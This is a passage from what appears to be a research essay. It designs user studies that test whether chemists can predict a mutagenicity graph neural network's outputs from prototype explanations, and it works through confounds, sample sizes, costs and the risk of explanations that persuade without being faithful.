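Each chemist would then predict the network's output for 20 new molecules without seeing similarity scores or highlighted atoms. The chemists would have to judge for themselves which molecules resemble the prototypes, so the task would test whether they can tell from the drawings what the network responds to.

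The random-prototype group is essential because any ten fragments from mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules may help a little by showing what each class tends to look like.

Choosing the molecules takes some care, because chemists have their own views on what makes a molecule mutagenic. Suppose the network is right about 80% of the molecules, and a chemist who ignores the network is right about 75%, with unrelated errors. The chemist's answer then matches the network's prediction when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

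$$0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25=0.65 .$$

The chemist would score 65% without having learned anything about the network. If half of the test molecules are ones the network got wrong, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50, so knowing chemistry alone no longer helps. A network with 80% accuracy would make about 87 errors on the 434 held-out molecules, enough to give each chemist a different random selection of ten wrong and ten right predictions. Researchers could then weight the results for right and wrong predictions by 80% and 20% to estimate how well people would do in ordinary use.

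The same molecules can also be used to test whether people notice the network's errors. After each guess, the chemist would see the network's prediction with its full explanation and say whether to believe it. The score to report is how much more often people believe right predictions than wrong ones. In HIVE, this difference was 19.6 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 3.2 for ProtoTree. Comparing the prototype group with the random-prototype group would show whether the learned prototypes widen the difference or make people more likely to believe any prediction, right or wrong.

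A counterfactual round would come closer to testing whether chemists can use the explanations. The chemist sees a molecule with its prediction and explanation, then sees the same molecule with its nitro group replaced by a methyl group (CH₃), and predicts whether the network's answer will change. The explanation describes only the original molecule, so the chemist can't just read the answer from it. Replacing the group rather than deleting it also avoids giving the network a molecule with missing atoms.

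### How many answers it takes

To begin with the simplest comparison, suppose people can predict the network's output 60% of the time when guessing would give p₀ = 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.98+0.41}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 194,$$

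with p₁ = 60%.

Ten chemists answering 20 questions each would give 200 answers, but these are not independent, because someone who has misunderstood the prototypes will tend to get many questions wrong. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the study needs 379 answers, or 19 chemists. With a correlation of 0.10, it needs 563 answers, or 29 chemists.

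Comparing two groups takes more people, since chance affects both scores. Detecting a difference between 50% in the random-prototype group and 60% in the prototype group takes about 388 independent answers per group. If answers from the same chemist have a correlation of 0.05, that means 38 chemists per group, or 114 for all three groups. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly four times as many.

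Fewer chemists would be needed if each were tested under more than one condition, because differences between people would partly cancel out. But a chemist who has already studied the real prototypes can't forget them before the no-explanation round, so the order of the conditions affects the result. Putting the no-explanation round first avoids this carryover, though practice may then account for some of the improvement.

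### Cost, experts and persuasion

Recruiting 114 chemists who know about mutagenicity and have no connection to the research team would be much harder than paying them. One of HIVE's heatmap studies cost $70 for 50 people at $12 an hour. ProtoPNet's explanations took twice as long to work through, so at the same rate its studies would have cost about $136 each. Even if the chemists charged $100 an hour, half an hour from each would cost $5,700 in total. Kim and colleagues also found that designing the study and building the interface usually takes more effort than paying for it.

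It would be cheaper to start with text, because ordinary online workers could do the whole study. ProtGNN's prototypes for Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, are short phrases that anyone can read. The test would again have to include many sentences that the network misclassified, because otherwise people could score highly just by judging whether each sentence is positive.

People without chemical training could also take part in the study on molecules and treat the drawings as patterns of coloured dots. They have no beliefs about nitro groups, so their scores would depend more directly on the drawings. HIVE similarly relied on people who didn't know their bird species. But a chemist recognises groups and rings in the drawings, and may therefore learn more from the same prototype or be more easily misled by it. Chemists might beat the random-prototype group even if laypeople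 could not.

Chemists' prior beliefs can distort the results even when the set of molecules is balanced. A chemist who expects nitro groups to matter may remember the one prototype that shows a nitro group and overlook the four that show rings. Asking the chemists before the study which groups they consider mutagenic would let researchers check whether the chemists' predictions followed the prototypes or their earlier opinions. The most informative molecules would be those for which the prototypes and the earlier opinions lead to different predictions.

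Persuasive explanations are the hardest problem, because developers can train a model to produce them. Teufel and colleagues describe explanation supervision, which trains a network both to predict correctly and to match its explanations to reference explanations. If chemists supply the references, the explanations will look right to chemists and would do well in a vote like SEAL's, but they could still misrepresent how the network reaches its predictions.

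People can also pass prediction tasks in this way, though less easily. If ProtGNN's explanation listed its best-matching prototypes with their classes, people could read the predicted class off the list even if every drawing were meaningless. Withholding the explanations of the test molecules prevents this. Even then, if large molecules in the dataset tend to have nitro groups, a chemist might use a drawing of a nitro group to predict the network's output well when the network actually responds to the size of the molecule. Including small molecules with a nitro group and large ones without would reveal the mistake.
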